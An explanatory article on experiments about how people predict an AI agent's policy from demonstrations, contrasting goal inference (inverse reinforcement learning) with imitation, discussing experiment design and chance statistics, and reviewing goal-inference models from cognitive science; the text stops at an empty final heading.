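# Experiments on how people reconstruct an AI agent's policy from demonstrations

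## What it means to reconstruct a policy from demonstrations

An AI agent is a program or robot that acts repeatedly in an environment, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. People who deal with an agent seldom see this rule. They see what the agent does in a few situations and form an idea of what it will do in others. Since the 2010s, researchers in robotics and in explainable reinforcement learning (the study of how to make agents trained by reward understandable to people) have run experiments on how people do this. They show participants some of an agent's behaviour, ask them to predict its actions in new situations, and try to find out how the participants made their predictions.

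The vocabulary comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions, and a grid of eight coloured tiles is enough to introduce it.

### Three demonstrations on eight tiles

| 1 yellow | 2 grey | 3 grey | 4 grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yellow | 6 blue | 7 yellow | 8 red |

An agent stands on one of these tiles and can move up, down, left or right. A run ends when it reaches the blue tile or the red one. A state is a situation the agent can be in, here the tile it stands on, and observers describe it by features such as colour. The policy gives an action for each of the six tiles where the agent still has a choice. A reward function scores outcomes numerically, and the policy maximises the total score. Suppose that reaching blue scores 10, reaching red scores 0 and every move subtracts 2. The agent's best move from tile 5 is then right, which scores 10 − 2 = 8. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement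 Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) uses slightly more general formal definitions, in which the policy gives each action a probability and rewards count for less the later they arrive.

A demonstration is a recorded state paired with the agent's action in it, or a sequence of such pairs, usually called a trajectory. Suppose an observer sees three demonstrations, in which the agent moves right on tile 1, down on tile 2, and right on tile 5. If somebody selected these three to convey the whole policy, they make up a policy summary. Summaries are useful because people cannot feasibly review an agent's behaviour in all possible states, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes. An observer could review the agent's behaviour on all eight tiles, but not in every state a car could encounter in traffic.

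Ruth and Omar have watched the same three demonstrations and are now predicting the agent's move from tile 7, where nobody has yet seen it. Ruth considers the agent's goal. It stepped onto the blue tile twice, and its other move took it closer to blue, so she concludes that it is trying to reach blue and predicts that it will go left. Omar tries to recall what the agent did on similar tiles. Tile 7 is yellow, and the agent moved right on both of the yellow tiles he saw, so he predicts that it will go right, onto the red tile.

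Ruth uses goal inference, working out a reward function from the agent's behaviour and planning from it. The formal model of this method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Omar uses imitation, formally modelled as imitation learning (IL). He predicts the action the agent took in similar states and attributes no goals to it. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treat both methods as hypotheses about how people generalise from examples. Neither hypothesis requires people to calculate anything explicitly. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, require only that a person have an implicit, qualitative understanding of the trade-offs a robot makes. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that an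 observer can have expectations about a robot's motion without mentally reproducing its optimiser.

A reconstruction is the policy that a person or a program attributes to the agent after seeing demonstrations. Ruth and Omar have different reconstructions, and each covers the three tiles that neither has seen. Ruth expects the agent to move down on tile 3 and left on tiles 4 and 7. Omar remembers that it moved down on grey, so he expects it to move down on tiles 3 and 4 and right on tile 7.

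Reconstruction accuracy is the share of unseen test states in which a person correctly predicts the agent's action. With the scores given above, the agent goes down on tile 3 and left on the other two, so Ruth gets three out of three and Omar gets one. Ruth was a little lucky on tile 3, because two routes from there to blue are equally short, and even someone who knew the reward function exactly would have had to guess which one the agent takes.

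Accuracy counts all wrong answers equally. Lage and colleagues also measure the difference in value between the agent's policy and the reconstructed one, so some mistakes count more than others. An agent that followed Omar's prediction on tile 7 would end on red with −2 when it could have had 8, a loss of 10. A wrong guess between two equally short routes would lose nothing.

### Why the demonstrations leave the policy open

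Three tiles remain without a demonstration, and the agent has four possible actions on each, so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 policies agree with everything Ruth and Omar saw. On tile 7, the agent goes left in 16 of these policies, right in 16, up in 16 and down in 16. The demonstrations alone therefore give no reason to prefer one answer about tile 7 over another.

Assuming, as Ruth does, that the agent maximises some reward function helps, but it doesn't settle what the agent will do on tile 7. Blue still scores 10 and each move still subtracts 2, but the score for red is now an unknown number x. On tile 2, the agent moved down and earned 8. It could have walked to red in three moves and earned x − 6, so x is at most 14. The other two demonstrations don't narrow x further. On tile 7, going left earns 8 and going right earns x − 2, which is more if x exceeds 10. So if x is between 10 and 14, the agent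 behaves exactly as it did in the three demonstrations but goes right on tile 7, away from blue.

| Unseen tile | Ruth predicts | Omar predicts | Agent, if red scores 0 | Agent, if red scores 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | down | down | down | down |
| 4 | left | down | left | down |
| 7 | left | right | left | right |

With red at 12, the results are reversed, and Omar now has three out of three and Ruth one. Omar understands the agent no better than before, because yellow never had anything to do with its moving right. He would go wrong on the next grid with a different layout.

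Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate its causes. If every state has the same reward, any behaviour is optimal, so a constant reward function always fits. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or (in their setting) adding the same amount to every state's reward, also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, which they compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. The remaining cause is real ambiguity, where two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the situations observed so far but different behaviour in others. Their example is a maze in which an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts.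 Its behaviour in this maze doesn't show whether only x carries a reward or whether another square, y, carries a smaller one and the agent crosses it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one altered maze, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

More observations of the same kind would not identify the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough. For problems with entropy regularisation (where the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices partly random), they show that observations from sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the reward function up to a constant.

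Where a demonstration starts can matter as much as the number of demonstrations. Brown and Niekum describe a six-tile grid with one grey tile and five white ones. The agent heads for the upper left corner and, when it starts in the upper right, goes around the grey tile. If future rewards are discounted by 10% per step, this detour is worthwhile only if the penalty for a grey tile is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. A demonstration from a less informative tile shows only that neither colour has a positive reward and that grey is no better than white, so their rewards could be equal. A demonstration from the upper right corner narrows the possible rewards as much as the entire policy would.

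Some of this ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to predict what the agent will do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 theoretical paper, notes that identifying a single reward function is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. Whether red scores 3 or −50, Ruth's predictions for the eight tiles stay correct. They may stop being correct when the surroundings change. A transfer test checks for this by changing the environment while keeping the agent's reward function the same. If a wall is built between tiles 5 and 6, an agent heading for blue must go up from tile 5 and around the wall, but Omar, who has seen it move right from tile 5, still predicts that it will move right.

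So any prediction about an unseen state depends partly on the observer's own assumptions. Ruth assumed that the agent has a goal and that a red tile is worth nothing to the agent if nobody has seen it approach the tile. Omar assumed that colour is the feature that matters. If he had looked at neighbouring tiles, he might have noticed that the agent stepped onto blue whenever blue was next to it, and he would have predicted left on tile 7 without considering goals. A person who gives Ruth's answer therefore hasn't necessarily used her method. People also have beliefs about an agent before they see any demonstrations, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) criticises earlier ways of choosing demonstrations for ignoring these beliefs. A learner model is a formal assumption about how a person generalises from demonstrations. Anyone who wants to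 choose demonstrations for their effect on people needs one, at least implicitly.

### Who has to anticipate an agent

Huang and colleagues imagine a passenger in a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a right turn. The car brakes suddenly to merge behind another vehicle because it rates speeding up and merging in front as unsafe. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety far above efficiency can anticipate the braking, but one who doesn't may be frightened. Hours of riding on an empty highway would give the passenger many demonstrations but may not reveal this priority, because a cautious car and an aggressive one both keep to their lane at the speed limit there.

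Lage and colleagues motivate their work with two examples, driving and recommending clinical treatment. For a program that recommends drugs, the state is a set of blood values and the action is a choice of medicines. A doctor who has seen its recommendations for a dozen patients would want to know what it will recommend for a patient whose values lie between or beyond theirs. She may not be able to guess what the recommendations are based on, in which case she can do little more than recall the most similar patient.

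People need to understand a software agent's policy before release, to check that its decisions match expectations and the law, and again after a failure, to find out what went wrong. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) describe both uses in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and add that people who delegate actions to autonomous agents tend to attribute intentions to them, as they do to other people. Suppose an agent that tidies files has deleted three old duplicates. Its owner concludes that it wants to remove redundant copies, but the deletions fit the aim of freeing disk space just as well. An agent with that second aim might delete the only copy of a large video, which an agent removing redundant copies would keep.

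### Predicting an agent, feeling that one understands it, and deciding well

Writers on the subject often run these together under the one word "understanding", and the experiments are hard to read unless they stay apart.

Reconstruction accuracy measures how well a user can predict an agent's actions. Gyevnar and Towers formally define the task as whether a user, given a state s and an explanation of a policy π, can pick out the action π(s) from the set of possible actions. Whether the user's choice is correct doesn't depend on their opinion of the explanation.

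Researchers find out whether people feel they understand an agent by asking them. A satisfaction rating is a participant's own report of how good, clear or sufficient an explanation was. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) isolate a narrower feeling, how able a user feels to predict a system's behavior, and distinguish it from the demonstrated ability to do so in an unseen situation. One item in their questionnaire reads "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Ruth could agree wholeheartedly, and with good reason, since her account of the agent is simple and fits all she has seen. But if red scores 12, she is wrong on two tiles out of three. Gyevnar and Towers conclude that researchers can learn users' opinions from subjective measures but cannot use them to establish whether an explanation works in practice. That seems right about prediction,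 though the feeling is worth measuring in its own right, since it may well influence whether people keep using a system.

Deciding well requires knowledge that neither of these supplies. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, a paper on programs that classify cases, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish what the program will output, what the correct answer is, and whether the program errs in the case at hand. The doctor may be able to predict confidently that the program will recommend both drugs for her next patient, but she needs to know about the disease to judge whether the patient should have both. Chen and colleagues argue that explanations drawn from the program's own behaviour can improve a person's grasp of what it will output, but cannot improve her grasp of the correct answer or of the program's errors without assumptions about what she already knows of the task.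 Demonstrations are records of such behaviour, so the argument plausibly applies to them too. Pagliarani and colleagues remark that a robot's behaviour can be predictable and still involve harmful contact. A person who knows exactly when a robot arm will swing can step aside, but she still has to decide whether it should be swinging in a room with other people in it.

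## How an experiment tests whether people can reproduce an agent's behaviour

Experimenters have to decide how much to tell participants about the agent's environment, whether to leave the demonstrations on the screen, which situations to ask about, what form an answer takes and what counts as correct. These decisions affect the scores, and some also push participants towards inferring the agent's goal or towards imitating its actions.

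### What participants know and see

Researchers usually explain how the environment works but withhold what participants are meant to learn from the agent's behaviour. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an online study of robot demonstrations, participants knew which features carried rewards and had to infer from five to seven demonstrations how much each was worth. Telling participants which features matter makes the task manageable, but it also tells them that the robot trades rewards off against each other. Their reasoning about rewards is therefore only weak evidence that they would reason this way unprompted.

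People can use outside knowledge to interpret familiar pictures. Anyone who sees a robot next to a patch of mud will guess that it avoids mud, with or without a demonstration. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) therefore replaced mud with yellow squares and recharging stations with green hexagons. Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, medicines and blood values in their clinical task for a similar reason. Such disguises make it easier to attribute correct answers to the demonstrations, but in the clinical task they also make participants unlike the doctor, who knows a good deal about the disease before seeing the program's first recommendation.

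Experiments differ in whether participants can still see the demonstrations when they answer. Lage and colleagues kept the whole summary on the left of the page while participants answered on the right, so they didn't have to remember it. Narayan had participants watch a robot move step by step, answer practice questions with feedback, and then take a final test without the demonstrations. A second test 24 to 36 hours later measured how much they retained. Of the 39 participants, 30 came back, and the three teaching methods did not differ significantly on either test. A visible summary probably favours imitation, because participants can look up the most similar state. When they work from memory, a goal such as reaching blue is easier to remember than two dozen separate tiles.

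Feedback matters too, because a correction shows what the agent did and is therefore another demonstration. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated learning from testing. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated program would classify curves, 20 times with feedback and then 20 times without, and only the last 20 predictions counted towards the results.

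Experimenters need to choose the test states as carefully as the demonstrations. If the agent goes right in seven test states out of nine, a participant who always answers "right" scores 78% without understanding anything. Lage and colleagues avoided this by choosing states in which the agent's actions were evenly represented.

### What counts as an answer

In the simplest test, participants predict what the agent will do next; giving its whole route is harder. Narayan gave a route a point only if it was optimal, and also calculated its regret, the difference between the best possible total reward and the route's own. On the eight-tile grid, the best routes from tile 4 take three moves and score 10 − 6 = 4. A participant gets no point for either a five-move detour to blue or a move straight down onto red. But the detour scores 10 − 10 = 0, a regret of 4, while the move onto red scores 0 −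 2 = −2, a regret of 6. Regret distinguishes participants who have the right idea but plan badly from those who are wrong about where the agent is heading.

Participants can also choose among several complete routes that the experimenter has drawn. They then don't have to draw a route themselves, and the chance level is known, but the result depends on which wrong routes are offered. If the wrong routes wander aimlessly, a participant can reject them all just by expecting the agent to be efficient. Narayan used better wrong routes, based on mistakes that participants in an earlier study had commonly made. In the practice phase, one group saw such a route, explained what was wrong with it and drew the correct one.

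An experiment can also ask people to identify the agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. One agent was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and then ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. For each question, 100 participants saw a game position with an explanation of the agent's behaviour there and chose among the four goals. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were right 53.0% of the time when the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar position, which is close to a demonstration. They were right 34.9% of the time with a forecast of the agent's future rewards, 28.7% with a sentence naming its next action and 22.5% with a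 map of the parts of the picture that influenced it.

These figures show which explanations helped people recognise a goal from a list. They cannot show whether people would have thought of goals by themselves, because the list supplies the idea. Omar could not answer such a question without attributing a goal to the agent. Someone who correctly identifies survival as the agent's goal may also still be unable to predict whether it will turn left or right at the next corner.

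To answer a counterfactual question, people name a change in the situation that would alter the agent's action, such as adding a wall that makes it go up from tile 5. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which deals with programs that classify cases, calls this task counterfactual simulation. It calls predicting the output for an unchanged case forward simulation. Ruth could easily work out where to put the wall, but Omar would have little information to work from.

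Some designs don't fit any of these forms. Participants in *CausalXRL* (2026) answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen a few steps later in a strategy game, and those in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) had to identify what had caused an agent to fail. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) inferred some of what participants believed about a virtual agent from how they moved a figure past it in a grid, without asking for a prediction. This is closer to how people meet robots in a corridor, but a participant might take a wide detour only out of caution.

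### The case for measuring behaviour

In 2025, Gyevnar and Towers listed the objective measures researchers can use, with the advantages and defects of each. They divided the measures by purpose into debugging (checking an agent or investigating a failure) and teaming (working alongside an agent).

| Purpose | Measure | Advantages | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predicting the next action or actions | Easy to verify; usable in any environment | Hard to set up when there are very many actions; sometimes easy to guess; explains little about long tasks |
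| Debugging | Choosing the agent's overall goal from a list | Easy to measure; robust to changes in the environment | Needs several reward functions, each with a description and a trained agent |
| Debugging | Predicting the next sub-goal | Explains a lot about long tasks | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Debugging | Finding a change that alters the action | Easy to verify; usable in any environment | The smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computing to verify |
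| Teaming | Score on a joint task | Usually easy to measure | People can do well without any explanation |
| Teaming | Conflicts between partners, such as blocking each other's way | A practical problem in real use | Hard to measure |
| Both | Time taken | Easy to measure | Very noisy; not necessarily related to how well an explanation works |

Gyevnar and Towers base their case for objective measures on what they call actionability, an explanation's ability to affect what people do. Researchers often call an explanation successful because participants rated it highly, without having tested it with its intended users for its intended purpose. Ratings may also change with the wording of a question or who is in the sample, which makes them hard to reproduce. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect ratings alongside objective measures, partly to find out whether people's confidence matches their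 performance.

They also have doubts about next-action prediction. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person could predict many of them individually without understanding the plan. The measure also can't be used with explanations that mention the next action, because they would give away the answer. Demonstrations avoid this problem as long as they don't include the test states. Predicting actions is still the most direct test of whether people can reconstruct a policy. Goal and counterfactual questions are useful additions, but a person could do well on either and still predict the agent's next action poorly.

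The time participants take to answer is a poor guide to their accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no reliable difference in time between right and wrong answers for three of their four kinds of explanation, and participants who took longer overall were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.325). Timing can still be evidence of how people think. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) describes software that records when a participant's screen shows a new situation and when the participant acts. In one experiment that used it, people steered through a maze themselves, and their response times suggested that they were reusing a stored route instead of planning a new one.

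### Ruling out other reasons for a right or wrong answer

A participant who misunderstands the rules will fail however good the demonstrations are, so most experiments begin with a quiz. Baer and colleagues turned away people who failed it twice. They did this before assigning anyone to a group, which matters because exclusions after assignment can leave the groups unequal. *CausalXRL* allowed three attempts, with an explanation from the experimenter between them, and everybody passed on the first. A quiz can miss some confused participants, as when Towers and colleagues removed people who got both introductory questions wrong but several of the rest wrote afterwards that they had been confused about the task.

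In states with several optimal actions, such as tile 3, a wrong answer may just be bad luck. Lage and colleagues left such states out of their grid test. When participants draw whole routes, a researcher can accept any optimal route, as Narayan did. The score then measures whether participants know what would be best for the robot, regardless of which optimal route it would choose.

Participants can answer correctly from prior expectations alone, without using the demonstrations. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation, to see whether its answers are random or biased. In an experiment on demonstrations, that group would know the rules but never have seen the agent act. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares each participant's own predictions. Participants watched part of an agent's trajectory and predicted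 its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The change between the two predictions excludes what they knew or guessed beforehand, though some of the change may come from having a second chance to think.

A bias toward one answer can distort measured accuracy, as it did in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Participants who read a sentence naming the next action chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was correct in only 100. They identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. Someone who chose "survive" that often without looking at the explanation would be right about that agent 36% of the time, rather than the 25% expected from guessing evenly among the answers.

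Randomly assigning people to separate groups keeps what they learn from one summary of an agent from affecting their answers about another. Lage and colleagues therefore used a between-subjects design, showing each participant one summary in one environment. Towers and colleagues showed everyone all four kinds of explanation in random order, which yields more answers per person but lets experience carry over. Separate groups require more participants. Narayan had 12 to 14 people in each group and estimated afterwards that at least 20, and perhaps 40, would be needed to detect the effects.

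The last control is to give an algorithm the same demonstrations and the same test. Suppose participants average four correct answers out of nine. If a goal-inference algorithm gets all nine right, the demonstrations contained enough information for somebody who reasons in that way, and the participants failed to extract it. If the algorithm also gets four, better demonstrations might help. The algorithm's score is a better measure of the demonstrations than of how well people should do, because the algorithm is given the relevant features as numbers, while participants also have to rule out irrelevant ones, such as how close the agent stays to the middle of the screen.

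### How much luck a short test allows

On a test with nine questions and four possible answers to each, someone who guesses has a 1/4 chance of getting each question right and can expect 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 correct answers. The probability of exactly k correct answers is the number of ways to choose k questions out of nine, multiplied by (1/4)^k × (3/4)^(9−k). This gives 0.039 for five correct answers, 0.009 for six, 0.001 for seven and almost zero for eight or nine. A guesser therefore gets five or more right about 5% of the time, so about five out of 100 guessers would appear to have understood the agent.

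Raising the cut-off would exclude more of the people who did learn something. A participant who can predict half of the agent's actions, twice the chance rate, gets five or more of nine questions right half of the time. Nine questions are too few to classify most individuals, whichever cut-off the researcher picks. With 36 questions, a guesser would get 14 or more right about 5% of the time, and the participant who can predict half of the actions would do so 93% of the time.

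A group's average is more informative than one person's score. Forty people answering nine questions each give 360 answers, and if they all guessed, their average would fall between roughly 20% and 30% in 19 experiments out of 20. A group average of 40% is therefore good evidence that at least some of them learned something, even if we can't tell which ones.

The same arithmetic applies to the goal study, where each participant answered four questions about each kind of explanation. A guesser gets three or four of them right 5.1% of the time, so about five in 100 guessers would. Five participants did so with the map of influential parts, eight with the sentence about the next action, nine with the reward forecast and 44 with the video. Towers and colleagues concluded that four questions gave too little data. *ReShap* (2026) had 50 participants work out an agent's move in the same game in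 only four trials, and they could see the agent's decision rules, so the test measured how well they read the rules more than how well they reconstructed them. Baer and colleagues asked 20 test questions with only two possible answers each, but a guesser would still get 16 or more right just 0.6% of the time.

Chance performance is harder to work out when participants draw whole routes. In an easy layout, the shortest route may be optimal whatever the rewards are, and a participant who has learned nothing will still draw it.

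### Finding out how a participant made the predictions

Even if Ruth gets a perfect score on a long test, researchers can't tell from the score whether she inferred a goal. They have three ways to investigate this, and each can mislead them.

Researchers can ask participants how they predicted the agent's behaviour. Lage and colleagues did this at the end of the experiment and coded each description as imitation, goal inference or neither. Narayan asked two of the three groups during the practice questions and collected 363 explanations. Explanations that referred to the costs of features and the trade-offs between them counted as goal inference, and those that referred to earlier demonstrations counted as imitation. Two coders agreed on 78% of the explanations that both had read. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when coders agree completely, was 0.63. The categories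 can differ between studies. Lage and colleagues counted a remark about the agent always working towards a blue square as goal inference, whereas Narayan put remarks that merely restated the robot's task in a separate "procedural" category. Both choices have some justification, since Lage and colleagues' participants had to discover the destination on the coloured grid, but counts from the two studies are not directly comparable.

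A larger worry is that people may not know, or may be unable to say, how they reached an answer. In the grid task, more than half of the descriptions were too vague to code. Baer and colleagues could check descriptions against a rule they had written themselves. Among participants who were shown fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications, but only 12 of those 23 named the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one and two named none, so relying on the descriptions would have meant misjudging almost half of the successful predictors. A correct description was more informative, as 12 of the 14 people who gave one also predicted well. Curves are harder to describe than coloured tiles, so the mismatch may be smaller for agents on a grid. Asking for descriptions during the task may also change what people do, which is why Narayan tried it as a teaching method.

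The alternative is to ignore what participants say and fit learner models to their answers. Suppose each model assigns a probability of 70% to the action it predicts and 10% to each of the other three. If goal inference predicts four of Omar's nine answers and imitation predicts two, his answers are 7 × 7 = 49 times as probable under goal inference as under imitation. However, pure guessing, with 25% for every action, makes the same answers about 1.6 times as probable as goal inference does. A comparison between two models always produces a winner, even if the participant used neither. The problem is worse with only one model. The method Narayan adopted from earlier work represents a learner's beliefs as a weighted set of possible reward functions and updates the weights after each demonstration or test answer. If Omar answered by imitation, the method would still convert his answers into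 beliefs about rewards.

Researchers can also choose test states on which the methods give different answers, as Ruth's and Omar's do on tile 7. In Lage and colleagues' grid test, a goal-inference algorithm given the demonstrations selected for goal inference predicted all nine test actions correctly. An imitation algorithm given the same demonstrations predicted only one, so the two must have disagreed on the other eight. With such a test, researchers must also check which wrong answers people give, because a score of one out of nine could come from an imitator or an unlucky guesser. These states are also unusual by design, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well people would predict the agent elsewhere.

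Such a test separates only two particular versions of the methods, so an imitator who also looks at neighbouring tiles could still be mistaken for someone who infers goals. People can also give Ruth's answer by guessing. With four possible actions, a guesser gives it a quarter of the time, so on nine questions like tile 7, about one guesser in 20 would give it at least five times.

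## The view that people infer the agent's goals

Ruth's prediction for tile 7 assumes that the agent wants to get somewhere and won't waste moves on the way, though she may not notice that she is assuming this. On the goal-inference view, people assume the same of anything they believe is acting on purpose, which is why their predictions can still hold when the surroundings change, as with the wall between tiles 5 and 6.

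Even infants seem to form expectations of this kind. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) describes experiments in which Gergely, Csibra and colleagues showed infants a coloured circle jumping over an obstacle to reach another object. The experimenters then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it took the direct path, and psychologists interpret longer looking as surprise. If the infants had expected the circle to repeat its old movement, the direct path should have surprised them more.

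In another of these experiments, infants watched an adult switch on a light box by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most of the infants used their foreheads too when they were tested a week later. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only a few did, and the others used their hands. Imitation itself may therefore depend on what the observer thinks the action was for.

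### From behaviour to a goal and back

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a model that makes numerical predictions. Planning leads from a goal to actions, and the observer reverses it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the probability that the observer assigns to a goal after watching the agent. The first factor on the right is the probability that an agent with this goal would have acted as it did in these surroundings. The second is the prior, the probability that the observer assigned to the goal beforehand. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for every candidate goal and scales the results to add up to 1.

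The first factor requires a theory of how an agent with a given goal behaves. In the model, the agent usually picks the best action but sometimes slips:

P(action | state, goal, environment) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the value of an action, defined here as the negative of the expected total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and at very high values it almost never makes a mistake.

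Suppose Ruth knows only that the agent on the eight tiles is heading for either blue or red, and considers both equally likely. She sees it go left from tile 3. Left is on a shortest route to blue, but an agent heading for red would waste two moves by going left, for a penalty of 4. With β = 0.5, the move is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable if the goal is blue, so Ruth's probability for blue rises from 50% to 88%. With β = 1, it would rise to 98%. If the agent had gone down instead, she would have learned nothing about its goal, because tile 7 is on a shortest route to both colours.

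To predict what the agent will do next, the observer averages over the goals that are still possible:

P(new actions | old actions) = Σ P(new actions | goal, new environment) × P(goal | old actions, old environment)

The Σ means that she adds up this product over all candidate goals. On tile 7, again with β = 0.5, an agent heading for blue would go left with a probability of 88% and up with 12%, if we ignore moves that end the run on the wrong colour. An agent heading for red would go right with 88% and up with 12%. Ruth therefore predicts left with 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 78%, up with 12% and right with 10%.

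The method can cope with changes to the environment because the new environment enters the formula separately from the old one. Ruth can add a wall to the grid, keep her 88% for blue and plan again. Baker and colleagues contrast this with programs that learn an agent's policy directly, which need many observations and do not generalise when the environment changes unexpectedly.

### Aliens in a maze

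The 2009 paper compares this model with people's judgements in three experiments. Participants watched a dot, which the experimenters introduced as a member of an intelligent alien species, move through a grid 17 squares wide. In the first experiment, 16 people saw animations with three marked destinations, A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. The animation paused before the alien arrived, and participants rated how likely each destination was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely each destination was to have been the alien's goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete routes by the same alien and rated which of two routes it was more likely to take from a new starting point.

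Baker and colleagues tested three versions of inverse planning, which differ in the goals an alien can have. They also tested a simpler rule, that the alien's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives each one's correlation with participants' average ratings, corrected for overfitting.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
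| Goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, because most of the aliens walked fairly directly towards something. It failed in a few cases where aliens walked around the wall although the gap offered a shortcut to B. Their latest steps pointed equally towards A and B, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely. Participants apparently reasoned that an alien heading for B would have used the gap, which requires remembering the whole path and considering a route the alien didn't take.

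The third experiment comes closest to policy reconstruction, since participants were asked about the alien's behaviour from a starting point they had not seen it use. In one condition, the alien repeatedly made a detour through the same empty square with nothing in its way, and participants expected it to make the detour from the new starting point too. In another, its routes also shared a square, but because of a wall, and participants expected it to go directly to its goal from the new starting point. Someone who had only noticed that the alien always passed through that square would have given the same answer in both conditions, so this result is better evidence for goal inference than any of the correlations.

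The high correlations are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because all four models in the table attribute goals to the agent. Baker and colleagues didn't test a model that copies actions from similar states, so we don't know how well one would have fitted. They also told participants that the aliens were intelligent, and in the first two experiments they gave participants the list of goals in the rating task. A different model fitted best in the third experiment, perhaps because people noticed what sort of goals the aliens had. In every experiment, the model that best explained the aliens' movements was also the one that best matched the participants' judgments.

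More recent work also compares people with models of observers who don't infer goals. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), 206 participants played a treasure hunt in which they could pay a little to watch another player's next step or pay more to move themselves. The other player knew where some useful objects were hidden but might be looking for a different treasure. A model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed the costs of watching matched how long people watched (a correlation of 0.83). It needed an average of 37.2 steps per game, compared with 37.9 for people and 44.2 and 46.4 for two models that didn't infer goals. In one game, participants stopped watching after about four steps, once they could tell that the other player was going somewhere of no interest to them. Because the game rewarded players for working out the other's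 goal early, it shows that people can infer goals when they are rewarded for it, but not that they do so by default.

### Costs as well as goals

A destination is a very simple reward function. Most of the agents that people want to predict make trade-offs, as the cautious car does between safety and speed. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people understand trade-offs from early childhood, because they assume that others choose whatever brings the greatest reward after subtracting the cost. In a simple case, the utility of a plan is

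U(plan) = sum of the rewards of the states it reaches − sum of the costs of its actions

and the observer uses Bayes' rule as before, but to infer rewards and costs together.

In one experiment with five-year-olds, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children said that it preferred crackers, although counting its choices would have suggested that it liked both equally. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked both the same. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. They drew different conclusions from the same action because they knew what each puppet wanted.

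The theory also predicts that taking something is most informative when it requires a lot of effort, and declining it is most informative when it requires little. Someone who climbs a mountain for an orange must like oranges very much, and someone who declines an orange on the table must hardly care for it. Taking the orange from the table reveals little, and so does declining to climb the mountain, since plenty of people who like oranges would decline.

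Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that this theory describes how people think others act, and that people's actual choices often violate it. An AI agent whose policy maximises a reward function may therefore fit the theory better than a human does. They also admit that different costs and rewards can explain the same behaviour. A man who takes the long way home may be avoiding a hill or enjoying the walk. They suppose that people start by treating actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this one fails.

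### What a detour reveals about a delivery robot

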